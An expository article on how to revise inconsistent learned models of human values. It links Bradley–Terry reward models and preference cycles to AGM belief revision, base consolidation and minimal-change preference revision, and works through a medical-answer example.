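# Principled rules for revising an inconsistent model of human values

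## Cycles and contradictions in a learned model of values

A value model is a learned representation of what a person or group prefers. It can be a list of comparisons, a ranking, or a reward function that gives every option a number. Developers of AI systems build value models because few people can fully describe what they want from a chatbot, but almost anyone can pick the better of two answers. These choices can be inconsistent. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no ranking agrees with all three choices. Revising the model then requires a rule for deciding which choices, if any, to discard. Logicians have studied the same problem for beliefs since the 1980s, and statisticians have long fitted rankings to conflicting comparisons. Very little published work connects the logicians' rules to learned models of value.

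### How comparisons become scores

The usual value model in AI development is the reward model, a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number meant to reflect how much people prefer that answer. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train chatbots towards answers that people like. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard recipe. A person marks one of two answers to a prompt as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single score, and train the whole model until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes other designs, in which reward models write out a rationale or evaluate an answer criterion by criterion and then combine the results. Single-number models nonetheless "remain the standard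 reward interface", according to *Open Rubric System* (2026).

The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices. If r(A) is the score of answer A, the chance that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A≻B) = 1/(1+exp(−(r(A)−r(B))))

Equal scores give a preference probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Inverting the formula converts a preference frequency P into a score gap of log(P/(1−P)), the log odds. If judges prefer A to B 80% of the time, the gap is log 4, or about 1.39. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

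### Gaps, ties and contradictions

A≻B means that someone judges A strictly better than B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats asymmetry as part of the meaning of preference, so someone who prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A. Two other situations are easy to confuse with conflict. In a tie, the person judges A and B equal in value. In a gap, she neither prefers one to the other nor judges them equal. The encyclopedia's example is someone who cannot say which is worse, the death of two acquaintances or the death of a friend. Improving A slightly usually distinguishes a tie from a gap. If A and B tie, she should prefer the improved A to B, but if there is a gap, she may still have no preference.

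Ties and gaps are both consistent. A gap may call for more information, but unlike a contradiction, it never forces anyone to retract anything.

Transitivity requires that A≻B and B≻C together imply A≻C. The transitive closure of a set of comparisons contains those comparisons and everything that follows from them by applying transitivity repeatedly. A cycle is a chain of strict comparisons that leads back to its start, such as A≻B, B≻C, C≻A. The closure of this cycle is contradictory because the first two comparisons imply A≻C, which asymmetry forbids alongside C≻A. Combining A≻C with C≻A also gives A≻A.

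The three comparisons, however, contradict one another only if we also assume transitivity. A person who rejects transitivity can keep all three, but philosophers still argue over whether she would be making a mistake.

### Why fitting hides the conflict

A reward model that gives each option a single score, r, cannot represent a cycle of preferences. The comparisons A≻B, B≻C and C≻A would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), and no number is larger than itself. The model cannot leave gaps in preference either, because any two scores are equal or one is higher. Its preferences are therefore complete and transitive, even if the judgements it learned from were not.

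Score differences around any loop sum to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example of three responses in a cycle, each beating the next in two thirds of judgements. Matching those frequencies would require a score gap of log 2 for each pair, but the gaps would then sum to 3 log 2, about 2.08, instead of zero. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves the general rule that scores can reproduce a set of preference frequencies exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop. This condition is stricter than the absence of a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 to 40, the majorities form a consistent ranking, but the log odds around the loop sum to about 0.41.

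Failing the test does not stop the training, because the fitting procedure has a unique best solution either way. Xing shows that when judgements are fairly evenly split, this solution keeps the part of the log odds that scores can express and discards the cyclic part. The finished scores form an orderly ranking, but the conflict remains in the original judgements and in a leftover error, which Dong and colleagues call the agreement cost. Ordinary disagreement among judges also raises the training loss, so the loss alone would not reveal a cycle. For a reward model, "inconsistent" therefore describes the data, and a rule for choosing which comparison to give up has to work on the data or on a model that still represents the comparisons separately.

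### Where the conflicts come from

One person can produce a cycle without being careless. In a 1987 example by Schumm, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive and the other balls look equally good to her. She prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball alone, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball alone. The cycle arises because some differences are too small for her to notice. The red ball in box 3 seems to her as good as either of the other two red balls, although she can tell those two apart.

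People do not seem to give cyclic answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, very often. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, had 98 economics students choose between health states that differed in the risk of immediate death, further years of life and days of migraine per week. They picked the figures so that a student who counted the attributes on which each option won would choose in a cycle. About 6% of the students gave cyclic answers in one series of choices and about 8% in the other. Tossing a coin for every choice would have produced 25%, since two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. The cycle that attribute-counting predicts was the rarer of the two. Some of the cycles were probably mistakes, since someone whose real ranking is A, B, C needs to misjudge only A against C to produce one. *Advancing preference testing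 in humans and animals* likewise calls violations of transitivity relatively scarce.

Plain reversals are more common. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons within and across sessions. The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated comparison around 6–20% of the time, more often where the choice involved more trade-offs. The rate may be higher when people compare AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is tiny, but the material is close to what reward models learn from. A reversal puts both A≻B and B≻A into the data. Keswani and colleagues point out that some reversals may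 reflect better judgement after reflection and others fatigue, and that it is rarely possible to tell which from a record of choices.

Pooling many people's judgements can create cycles even when each person is consistent. Suppose three labelers rank the answers A‑B‑C, B‑C‑A and C‑A‑B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, known since the eighteenth century. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that as the number of answers grows, the probability that some of them form such a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. The simplest version of the proof assumes that each labeler's ranking is drawn at random from all possible rankings. Real labelers surely agree more than that, so the theorem is a poor guide to how many cycles a given dataset contains.

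Xing measured the cyclic part of preferences in Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two language models. In 15,001 votes across 32 models, it made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where noise was the only cause. Noise alone would rarely produce so much (p = 0.008), so the conflict is real, though small. The votes were pooled over prompts as well as voters to compare whole models, and pooling over prompts can also create cycles.

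Many datasets could not reveal a cycle even if there were one. Detecting a cycle requires judgements on all three pairs among the same three answers, and determining whether it comes from disagreement between people or from one person's inconsistency also requires a record of who made each judgement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used one dataset in which most comparisons had a single labeler. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that preference datasets which keep each annotator's labels are scarce, and reports that two experts judging the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time.

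General principles can also conflict with verdicts on particular cases. A person may hold that one ought to keep promises but also judge that a driver should break a promise to avert a serious accident. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) takes this kind of conflict from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Read as a rule without exceptions, the principle implies that keeping the promise is better, which contradicts the verdict. Ross resolved the conflict by treating the principle as one reason among several, to be weighed against the others in each situation. Reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy, lets a person revise either principles or verdicts until they are consistent, and *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) also allows revision of background theories about the world.

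Annotators face this clash in their daily work. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares AI alignment to judging, where someone has to apply broad principles to situations their writers did not anticipate. If the guidelines favour cautious answers and an annotator picks a frank one, the dataset records her choice but not the principle she set aside.

### Three answers to one medical question

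In an invented example, a chatbot can answer a medical question in three ways, A, B and C, and its developers have collected 100 judgements on each pair.

| Pair | Judgements | Majority verdict | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 to 20 | A≻B | 1.39 |
| B and C | 60 to 40 | B≻C | 0.41 |
| C and A | 55 to 45 | C≻A | 0.20 |

The majority verdicts form a cycle. The log odds around it sum to about 1.99, so no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three frequencies. A Bradley–Terry fit will still rank the options A, then C, then B, which contradicts two of the three majorities.

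We can't tell from these counts whether anybody is confused. They could have come from one indecisive person over many sittings, or from 100 people who each judged every pair and never contradicted themselves: 40 who rank the answers A‑B‑C, 35 who rank them C‑A‑B, 20 with B‑C‑A and 5 with A‑C‑B. In the second case, the people want different things and none of their judgements is mistaken.

The preference for C over A seems the natural verdict to change, because an evenly divided public would give C at least 55 votes out of 100 about 18% of the time. But if doctors judged that pair and passers-by judged the rest, the narrowest majority might be the one most worth keeping. Whoever chooses which comparison to give up also decides what the chatbot tells the patient, because giving up C≻A leaves A as the best answer, giving up A≻B leaves B, and giving up B≻C leaves C.

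The literature offers five main ways to handle contradictions in a model of values. In the AGM theory of rational belief change (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985), which later writers have adapted to preferences, people give up their least entrenched commitments, the ones they are least reluctant to lose. Dynamic preference logic ties every change to an event, such as a suggestion, a command or a new reason, and gives a rule for how the event changes the ordering. Transitivity repair replaces the cyclic comparisons with the nearest ranking or set of scores that has no cycle. A fourth approach is to keep the cycle, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a cyclic component to the preference model alongside the ordinary scores. The fifth is to show the people who made the judgements where their answers conflict and ask which one they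 want to change.

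## Giving up the least entrenched commitments: the AGM approach

AGM theory grew partly out of the study of law. In the early 1980s Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson studied how legal codes change, including what a legislator must do to repeal a rule that other rules still imply. Peter Gärdenfors came to belief change from the logic of "if" sentences. Their joint paper, *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985), gave a general method for removing a commitment from a theory and proved which principles the method obeys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, revised July 2026) still places their model at the core of the field.

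### Expansion, contraction and revision

In AGM theory, sentences represent commitments, and a belief set K contains every logical consequence of its members. No one thinks through all those consequences. The encyclopedia uses the philosopher Isaac Levi's interpretation of K as what someone is committed to believing, whether or not she has noticed. If we count transitivity and asymmetry among the rules of logic, a judge who holds A≻B and B≻C is committed to A≻C even if she has never compared A with C.

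Her belief set can change in three ways. Expansion, written K+p, adds a sentence p along with everything that now follows, and removes nothing. If she adds C≻D, she also gets A≻D and B≻D. Contraction, K÷p, removes p. She can't contract by A≻C just by deleting it, because A≻B and B≻C would bring it straight back, so at least one of those has to go too. Revision, K∗p, adds p and removes whatever conflicts with it. The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two operations, with ¬p for "not p":

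K∗p = (K÷¬p)+p

To accept C≻A, the judge first withdraws her commitment to its being false. To do this, she must give up A≻C and at least one of the comparisons that together imply it. Then she adds C≻A. The first step, called contraction, is the difficult one because logic alone does not determine which comparison she should give up.

### Remainders and the representation theorem

A contraction should remove no more than it must. AGM theory therefore starts from remainders. A remainder is a subset of K that does not imply p but would imply it after gaining any further member of K. There are usually several. A selection function γ picks the best ones, and the contraction keeps what all the selected remainders have in common:

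K÷p = ⋂γ(K⊥p)

K⊥p stands for the set of remainders. The name for this method is partial meet contraction, "meet" being a mathematician's word for intersection.

Picking a single remainder keeps too much. If K contains p, it also contains "p or q" and "p or not q" for every sentence q, because both follow from p. Every remainder keeps at least one sentence from each such pair, so if the judge then adds "not p", she must also accept either q or "not q". Changing her mind about A and C would therefore give her firm opinions on answers she has never seen. Rott calls this inflationary in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*. Retaining only what all the remainders share removes too much. If a revision contradicts an old belief, only the new sentence and its consequences remain, so accepting C≻A would erase the judge's views on every other question. Partial meet contraction allows choices between these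 extremes.

Contractions of this kind satisfy six basic postulates. In the table, Cn(X) means the set of all consequences of X.

| Postulate | Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K÷p = Cn(K÷p) | The result contains all its own consequences |
| Success | If p is not a logical truth, K÷p does not contain p | The unwanted sentence really goes |
| Inclusion | K÷p ⊆ K | Contraction adds nothing |
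| Vacuity | If K does not contain p, K÷p = K | Removing what was never there changes nothing |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K÷p = K÷q | Wording makes no difference |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K÷p)+p | Putting p back restores everything lost with it |

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's representation theorem states that an operation satisfies the six postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction for some selection function. Someone who objects to the results of partial meet contraction therefore has to reject at least one postulate. But the theorem does not single out one correct contraction. Oveisi, Delgrande and colleagues (2017), in *Kernel Contraction and Base Dependence*, point out that different agents could change their beliefs differently in the same situation, and that the postulates only exclude changes that are invalid or unnecessary.

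Revision has its own six postulates. Closure and extensionality carry over from contraction, and inclusion now requires that K∗p contain nothing beyond K+p. Success requires the result to contain the new sentence, which many writers dispute. Consistency requires the result to be consistent whenever the new sentence is. Under vacuity, if the new sentence does not conflict with K, revision is the same as expansion and removes nothing from K.

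Even vacuity has a counterexample, which Lin, in *Belief Revision Theory*, adapts from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, so she suspends judgement about whether both were Italian or both French. Then she learns that Verdi and Satie were compatriots. This is compatible with everything she now believes, so vacuity requires her to keep believing that Satie was French and to conclude that all three were. Yet it seems reasonable for her to suspect that all three were Italian. Her original belief about Verdi still seems to matter, but a belief set contains only her current beliefs.

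### Entrenchment

A selection function can be quite erratic. Gärdenfors proposed that contraction should instead follow an ordering of sentences by entrenchment. In the encyclopedia's account, more entrenched beliefs are more useful in inquiry or deliberation, so a scientist should usually give up a single factual claim before a law of nature. Write p≤q for "p is at most as entrenched as q", and p<q for "p is less entrenched than q". The ordering has to satisfy five postulates:

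- Transitivity: if p≤q and q≤r, then p≤r.
- Dominance: if p implies q, then p≤q. Nobody can give up q and keep a sentence that implies it.
- Conjunctiveness: p≤(p and q) or q≤(p and q). A conjunction is as entrenched as its weaker half.
- Minimality: if K is consistent, the sentences outside K are exactly those at the bottom of the ordering.
- Maximality: only logical truths are at the top.

The first three conditions together imply that any two sentences are comparable. A judge who wants to repair her preferences this way therefore needs an entrenchment ordering with no cycles and no gaps, even if her preferences have both. Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM* that AGM theory gives limited guidance on how to obtain such an ordering from users or data.

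A simple rule turns the ordering into a contraction. Unless p is a logical truth, which nothing can remove, a sentence q in K survives contraction by p if and only if

p < (p or q)

Giving up "p or q" means allowing that both might be false, so q survives contraction by p when that is harder to accept than the falsity of p alone. For example, the judge holds A≻B and B≻C and wants to contract by A≻C. Suppose she would give up B≻C more readily than A≻B, and holds A≻C only as firmly as B≻C. Since A≻B implies "A≻C or A≻B", dominance makes the disjunction at least as entrenched as A≻B, and so more entrenched than A≻C. A≻B therefore stays, and B≻C has to go because the two together would imply A≻C.

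Contractions built in this way are exactly the partial meet contractions in which a transitive preference relation picks the best remainders. They satisfy two further postulates about giving up conjunctions. Anything that survives both contraction by p and contraction by q also survives contraction by "p and q". And if contracting by "p and q" removes p, anything that survives that contraction also survives contraction by p.

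Rott proves that AGM theory does not always give up the least entrenched belief, although he collects a string of authorities who summarize it that way. A story fits his formal example. A developer believes, in rising order of firmness, that Ann prefers answer A, that Ann is not a doctor, and that if Ann is a doctor she prefers A. He then learns that Ann is a doctor. Two of his beliefs together contradict the news: "Ann prefers A" and "if Ann prefers A, she is not a doctor", which he holds only because he thought she wasn't one. The first is less entrenched, yet the AGM rule keeps it and drops the second, because his firmest belief, that Ann prefers A if she is a doctor, combines with the news to support the first again. The summary does hold in one special case, where the two clashing beliefs together are equivalent to the denial of the news.

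Rott is equally critical of the idea that AGM revision makes the smallest possible change. Given any two different ways of revising K to accept a sentence that contradicts it, each differs from K on some sentence where the other agrees with K, so comparing the sets of differences never shows that one change is smaller.

### Only one inconsistent belief set

AGM revision suits someone whose commitments are consistent until a new one arrives. If they hold A≻B and B≻C and then decide that C≻A, revision by the Levi identity first gives up enough of the old commitments to make room for C≻A, then adds it. But a value model learned from many judgements may contain the whole cycle from the start, in which case the method has no consistent set of commitments to revise.

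The trouble is that belief sets are closed under logical consequence. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a belief set that contains A≻B, B≻C and C≻A also contains B≻A, every other comparison, and the denial of each. Every other contradictory model has the same closure, because the only inconsistent belief set, according to the encyclopedia, is the whole language.

Oveisi and colleagues illustrate the loss with two small collections of sentences, {p, ¬p, q} and {p, ¬p, ¬q}. Similarly, two models of preferences might share a conflict over A and B, while the first also contains D≻E and the second E≻D. A sensible repair would resolve the conflict and leave the comparison of D and E alone. But once both models are closed under consequence, they are identical, and each contains both D≻E and E≻D. The consistency postulate still requires a revision to produce a consistent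 result, but any difference between the two results would have to come from the entrenchment ordering or the selection function.

### Bases, kernels and consolidation

A belief base contains only the beliefs someone holds independently. Their consequences also count as beliefs, but disappear when the beliefs that support them are given up. The encyclopedia's example is a vote on steel subsidies. Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support the subsidy and, separately, that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Abe and Bob have identical belief sets but different bases, and both expect her to vote yes. When they learn that the party is against the subsidy, Abe still expects a yes, but Bob now expects a no because his expectation depended on the party's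 position.

The same goes for comparisons. One judge may prefer A to C after comparing them directly, while another infers A≻C from A≻B and B≻C. If both withdraw B≻C, only the first still prefers A to C.

Because a base is not closed under logical consequence, it can contain a contradiction without containing every other sentence. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson used this in the 1990s to define consolidation, which makes an inconsistent base consistent by removing some of its elements. One way to choose which elements to remove uses kernels. A p‑kernel is a subset of the base that implies p but would no longer do so if any member were removed. For consolidation, the relevant kernels are those that imply a contradiction. An incision function selects at least one member of each, and consolidation removes the selected members. Every inconsistent subset of a finite base contains at least one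 of these kernels, so the remaining base is consistent.

Ribeiro and Thimm (2021), in *Consolidation via Tacit Culpability Measures*, give the three postulates that Hansson proved characterise this operation. The result must be consistent, it must be a subset of the original base, and for every removed element there must be a consistent subset of the base that becomes inconsistent when that element is added. They also show how a ranking of the elements can determine which ones to remove. The incision function selects the least entrenched members of each kernel, including all those tied for last place.

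The older method, which uses remainders and a selection function, also works on bases. It chooses what to keep, whereas an incision function chooses what to remove. *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (2014) proves that the two methods produce the same results for belief sets. For bases, incision functions are more general, since they permit some results that no selection of remainders would produce.

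### The three answers as a base

According to the encyclopedia, partial meet contraction can operate on preference sentences, with some modifications to AGM theory. The application below to the three-answer example illustrates the definitions and is not a published result.

Suppose the base consists of the three majority verdicts, A≻B (80 of 100 judgements), B≻C (60) and C≻A (55), with transitivity and asymmetry as rules of logic. Any two verdicts are consistent, but all three together are not. The only kernel is therefore the whole base, and the incision function must remove at least one comparison from it. If we measure entrenchment by the number of judgements, it removes C≻A, which has the fewest. The revised model then ranks the answers A, B, C, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit ranks them A, C, B.

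Dropping C≻A reverses the verdict rather than just withdrawing it, because A≻B and B≻C imply A≻C, the opposite of what 55 of the 100 judges said. To stay neutral between A and C, a developer would also have to give up A≻B or B≻C. She might have grounds to give up B≻C, since its majority differs from the one for C≻A by only five judgements, which could easily be chance. If she treats the two as equally entrenched, she gives up both and keeps only A≻B. The model then ranks A above B but doesn't rank C against either, so it can't determine whether A or C is the best answer to give the patient.

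If a judge in a cycle feels equally sure of all three comparisons, they are equally entrenched, so consolidation removes all three and leaves the base empty. Ribeiro and Thimm use the term "severe consolidation" for removing every element that takes part in a conflict. Selecting all the remainders also empties the base here, because no comparison belongs to all three remainders.

The majority verdicts omit the minority judgements. Suppose the base instead contains all six comparisons that anybody made, including B≻A (20 judgements), C≻B (40) and A≻C (45). It now has five kernels: three pairs of opposite comparisons, such as A≻B and B≻A, and two cycles, one in each direction. Removing the least supported member of each kernel eliminates B≻A, C≻B and A≻C from the pairs and C≻A from the original cycle. The least supported member of the reverse cycle is B≻A, which has already been removed. This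 leaves A≻B and B≻C, as before.

But A≻B and B≻C together imply A≻C, so the procedure has discarded 45 people's judgement only to derive it again from other people's. Ribeiro and Thimm discuss another of Hansson's postulates, relative closure, which forbids removing an element that the remaining elements still imply. Under this postulate, A≻C stays in the base alongside A≻B and B≻C. The ranking is the same, but A≻C no longer depends on the other two, so the model will still prefer A to C if the developer later withdraws B≻C.

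Almeida and Casals report that exact AGM revision is co-NP-complete, so every known method can take far too long on large models in the worst case. A model containing only comparisons is easier to handle, because a computer can quickly check whether they form a cycle. But the number of cycles can grow exponentially with the number of options, so listing every kernel soon becomes impractical. Comparisons that lie on no cycle are never candidates for removal.

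### Two principles and a fact

Kernels can mix principles with facts. Suppose that a chatbot's value model contains three sentences:

- T: always tell patients the truth.
- D: never cause a patient distress.
- F: telling this patient the truth will cause her distress.

T, D and F are inconsistent if nobody can have a duty both to do something and not to do it. Any two of them are consistent, so the three form a single kernel with three remainders. Keeping {T, F} means telling her the truth and accepting the distress. Keeping {D, F} means not telling her the truth. Keeping {T, D} retains both principles and gives up the fact.

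The third option is worse than it looks, because T and D together imply that telling this patient the truth will not distress her. The model would be deriving a comforting prediction about a real person from its principles. A ranking by weight of evidence could well select this option if thousands of judgements supported each principle and a single nurse's note supported the fact.

Wassermann's *Local Diagnosis* describes an incision function, used to diagnose faulty circuits, that avoids this result. An engineer knows how the components are connected, assumes that each one works, and then observes an output that should be impossible. The function keeps the observation and the wiring diagram, and removes only assumptions of the form "this component works", as few as will restore consistency. In her example, the output is impossible if components Y and Z both work, so giving up either assumption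 is enough. Treating T and D as the assumptions and F as the observation protects F in the same way. The success postulate of AGM revision would also have protected F if F had been new information added to a model that held only T and D.

The choice between T and D remains. If the model treats the two principles as equally entrenched, it keeps only what {T, F} and {D, F} have in common. That leaves F, the fact that the patient will be upset, and no principle to apply. Even if only D is removed, it is removed for every patient, including those whom the truth would not upset, because a base element can only be kept or removed whole.

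The builder of the base can limit the loss by listing weaker principles separately. "Never cause a patient distress by any means other than telling the truth" follows from D and does not conflict with T and F. If it is listed separately, it stays when D is removed. How much the model loses therefore depends on how finely the builder divided its principles beforehand. Ross's view treats principles as reasons to weigh against each other, so neither D nor T would have had to be removed.

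### Recovery

Under recovery, the most disputed of the AGM postulates, removing p and then adding it back restores every belief that was removed with it. This is sometimes right. If someone stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds it, she seems to regain all her original beliefs.

In the encyclopedia's best-known counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later, a reliable source informs her that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery then requires her to believe again in both the son and the daughter, though her only evidence for either was the novel. In a second, stranger example, someone believes that George is a mass murderer, then stops believing that he is a criminal. When she learns that George is a shoplifter, and therefore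 a criminal, she must again conclude that he is a mass murderer.

Closure causes this problem too. If K contains q, it also contains the weaker sentence "if p, then q". That conditional doesn't help derive p, so every remainder keeps it. When p is added back, p and the conditional together imply q. In the example, the reader kept "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which she had believed only because it followed from her belief that Cleopatra had a son.

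Logicians have tried to find contractions of belief sets without this property. According to the encyclopedia, the most plausible attempt is severe withdrawal, developed by Rott and Maurice Pagnucco, which keeps q only if p<q. But under severe withdrawal, given any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one cannot be given up without also giving up the other. A scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but severe withdrawal allows this for at most one of them. The encyclopedia describes finding a plausible contraction of belief sets without recovery as an open problem.

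Bases avoid the problem because they need not contain the stray conditionals. Hansson's postulates for partial meet contraction of a base replace recovery with relevance, which allows an element to be removed only if some set between the result and the original base does not imply p but would if the element were added. Suppose a model's base is A≻B and B≻C, and its developers contract by A≻C and lose B≻C. Later, new judgements favour A over C, so they add A≻C to the base. A belief set would still have contained "if A≻C, then B≻C", so B≻C would have returned without anyone comparing B and C again. The base contains only A≻B and A≻C, so the order of B and C stays open until somebody judges that pair.

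## Revision rules for preference orderings

AGM theory treats comparisons like any other sentences. But nearly all logical inferences from comparisons rely on transitivity, and people usually want a ranking at the end, because a chatbot can give only one answer and a web page has to list its items in some order. Since the 1990s, a few logicians have reformulated contraction and revision for preferences to account for these features.

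### Hansson's four operations

In 1995 Sven Ove Hansson distinguished four ways a person's preferences can change. In revision, the person acquires a preference, such as one for A over B. In contraction, they stop holding one. Addition introduces a new alternative, and subtraction removes one. Subtraction can end a conflict without overruling anybody. For example, if the developers of the medical chatbot withdraw any one of its three answers, the cycle ends because only two answers and one majority verdict remain.

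New alternatives are harder to accommodate. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues point out in *Preference Change* (2015) that most models of rational action define every option in advance and let preferences change only when beliefs do. Their rules, like Hansson's, preserve consistency with as little change as possible, but they also cover preferences that change when an agent discovers unforeseen possibilities.

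AGM theory uses the Levi identity to define revision in terms of contraction. Hansson instead defined contraction in terms of revision. On his account, contracting by A≻B means opening one's preferences to the possibility that A is not better than B.

In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2011) explains how Hansson's revision works. The model represents a person's preferences by a set of preference relations, each of which is a list of comparisons. She holds a preference if it appears in every list, so her preferences can have gaps, since A≻B may appear in some lists and not in others. After a revision, the new preference must hold, and the new set must be as similar as possible to the old one. Hansson measures the distance between two lists by counting the comparisons that appear in only one of them.

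Suppose someone prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. She tries the Afghan and Chinese menus again and comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Three rankings fit her new preference:

| New ranking | Comparisons reversed | Hansson's distance from the old ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 | 4 |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 | 4 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 | 6 |

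Each reversal counts as two changes, because it removes one comparison from the list and adds its opposite. The measure rules out the last ranking but leaves the first two tied.

One remedy, suggested by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is for the input to specify both the comparison and which item moves while the others keep their places. If she now likes Chinese food more, the new ranking is Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi. If she now likes Afghan food less, it is Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan. Hansson's model can use this information by first minimising changes among the items meant to stay in place, and considering other changes only to break ties. But if Afghan and Chinese swap places, the result is the ranking that the distance excluded.

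Grüne-Yanoff defends minimal change on practical grounds. Working out new preferences and living up to them takes effort. An old preference may be the result of reasoning that the person has since forgotten, and people need fairly stable preferences to make long-term plans. He adds that these are reasons to keep a preference only as long as the person has no better reason to give it up.

Such a reason could come from similarities between the options. Suppose the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, and the Chinese one is quite different. If she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan food, that might be a reason to prefer it to Bangladeshi food too. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that the excluded ranking is now the best, and that Hansson's model can't easily represent a rule like "if this comparison changes, that one must change as well". He seems right about the model but wrong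 about the ranking. The ranking Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi also puts Chinese food first, and it keeps her preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi, which she has no reason to give up. The similarity between the two restaurants therefore breaks the tie in favor of this ranking, but doesn't justify the larger change.

The size of a change also depends on what one counts. Grüne-Yanoff compares Hansson's model with a Bayesian one by the philosopher Richard Bradley, which gives every option a number, as a reward model does. If the options rank A, B, C, D, moving A to the bottom reverses three comparisons and moving C to the top reverses two, but each move changes only one number. Grüne-Yanoff prefers to count comparisons, because he thinks the effort of changing one's mind depends on how many pairwise judgements have to change. *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* (2026)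 shows that a standard way of updating imprecise probabilities can require people to drop preferences that a minimal revision could keep.

A gap in someone's preferences can prevent a tie between possible revisions. For example, suppose two people both prefer A to B and B to C, but only the second explicitly prefers A to C. Both come to prefer C to B, and later B to A. The first person ends up with C≻B and B≻A, which don't conflict. The second held A≻C≻B just before the last change, so adding B≻A leaves her with a tie between B≻A≻C and C≻B≻A. Hansson's model can represent this difference only if it forbids cycles without automatically adding the preferences that follow by transitivity. A belief base similarly separates explicit beliefs from those that merely follow from them.

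### Counting the comparisons removed

*Efficient Minimal Preference Change* (Alechina, Liu and Logan, 2018) uses a much smaller language than Hansson's. It has sentences saying that one option is better than another, that two are equally good or that two are incomparable, but it has no "not", "or" or "if". A preference set contains everything that follows from its members by transitivity and a few similar rules.

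The small language avoids two problems with belief sets. A contradiction no longer implies everything. For example, the closure of a cycle among A, B and C contains every comparison between those three options, in both directions, but nothing about D and E. The recovery postulate also fails, because the set contains no conditionals that could restore a lost comparison. Alechina and colleagues keep the other AGM postulates for contraction, and in place of recovery they specify exactly how many comparisons a contraction removes.

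In their example, Alice ranks apples first, then pears, oranges and bananas. She learns that bananas are far healthier than apples and now prefers them. To make room for the new preference, she has to give up apples≻bananas. Apples≻pears and pears≻bananas also imply it, as do apples≻oranges and oranges≻bananas, so some of these must go too. The smallest possible number of removals is

cost(A≻B) = (number of options ranked between A and B) + 1

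Removing A≻B so that transitivity doesn't restore it takes at least one removal for A≻B itself and one for each option between A and B, which makes three for Alice. Each option C between them provides a route from A to B through A≻C and C≻B, and no two routes share a comparison, so each route needs its own removal. Deleting A≻B and A≻C for every such C is enough. Transitivity doesn't restore any of the deleted comparisons, because any route from A to C would start with A≻D for some other option D between A and B, and that comparison has been deleted too.

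This criterion is stricter than the AGM one. Alice could keep only apples≻pears and oranges≻bananas. Putting back any other comparison would restore apples≻bananas, so the pair is a remainder in the AGM sense. But she would give up four comparisons when giving up three would be enough.

The three removals can still take different forms, and they lead to very different rankings once Alice adds bananas≻apples:

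| Removed along with apples≻bananas | Alice's new ranking |
|---|---|
| pears≻bananas, oranges≻bananas | bananas, apples, pears, oranges |
| apples≻pears, apples≻oranges | pears, oranges, bananas, apples |
| apples≻pears, oranges≻bananas | pears, bananas, apples, oranges |

Alechina and colleagues describe the first two contractions, and the third also satisfies their definition. Their algorithm always produces the first, by deleting the comparisons that rank something in between above the lower option. That suits Alice, who has learned something good about bananas. If she had learned something bad about apples instead, the second contraction would have made more sense, but the algorithm would still have put bananas at the top.

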